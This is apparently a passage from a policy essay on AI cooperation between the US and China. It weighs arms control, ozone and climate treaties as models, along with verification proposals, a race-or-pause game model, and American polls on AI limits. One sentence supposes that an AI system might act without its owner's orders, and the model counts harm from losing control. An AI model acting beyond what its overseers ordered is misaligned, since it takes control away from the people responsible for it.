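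Researchers have proposed ways around this. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check whether a company described the training run truthfully. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that with enough preparation, the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed. Neither system exists on the scale a treaty would need. Even the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI invited have received less than the employee-like access the companies promised, according to Mowshowitz, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Chinese inspectors in California would presumably get less access than these evaluators.

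The article also describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In the model, two countries are racing and each can pause or continue. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize. Both pause if they think disaster is likely and severe enough, and both race if the prize looks large and the danger small. In between, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

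In this model, a bigger prize leaves fewer agreements worth keeping, so "whoever wins AI wins" is close to the worst thing both sides could believe. The writer infers that making China more afraid of accidents would do more for an agreement than cutting off its chips. That is plausible within the model, but in practice a leader can pause for longer if its rival is 13 months behind than if it is seven months behind. Chip controls may therefore make restraint by one side easier even as they make a treaty harder.

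Arms control is also an imperfect guide to cooperation on AI. The superpowers had roughly equal arsenals when they agreed to cap them, whereas China is behind in AI and wants to catch up. Capping missiles saved governments money because missiles earned nothing, but most AI belongs to private companies that expect to make large profits from it. Unlike a missile in its silo, an AI system might also do something its owner never ordered. This difference ought to help cooperation, because a country has a reason to restrain its own dangerous systems even if its rival does not.

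AI cooperation therefore seems likely to involve only a few companies, as the ozone treaty did, but also most of Kyoto's political difficulties and a military rivalry that neither treaty's negotiators had to face. Climate is probably the better guide to the bargaining, because the costs could be high, many politicians doubt the danger, and the country that is behind claims a right to catch up. Ozone is more useful as a source of rules, such as extra time for the country that is behind, funding, and a trade ban that ends when a country complies. The comparison could quickly shift toward ozone if an accident persuaded both governments that the danger was real, since the ozone talks also had doubters until the estimates of harm became too large to ignore.

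### Public opinion on limits and on China

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults the same year, and 64 per cent said either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever build it.

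These majorities resemble those in the climate polls and should be read with the same caution. The questions mentioned no downside to delay, and the second poll came from an organisation that wants limits. Neither question specified what China would do. Respondents may have taken "more slowly" to mean that a product would arrive in March instead of January, and they might answer differently if they pictured China's army getting the technology first.

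Researchers could adapt the climate experiments to AI by describing the same limit to everyone, with the same effect on prices and safety, and varying only whether China accepts it too. If the results resembled those for climate, Chinese participation would add some support, but most people would favour the limit without it. AI may be different, because a Chinese system that finds vulnerabilities in American computers threatens security in a way that a Chinese cement plant does not. A second experiment could hold China's choice fixed and vary what it gains, telling some people that Chinese hospitals will have better diagnostic software and others that Chinese hackers will have better tools. If only the information about hackers reduced support, Americans would be worried about what China might do to them. If the information about hospitals reduced it as well, they would object to China doing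 better at all, which is the attitude people often attribute to the senators of 1997.
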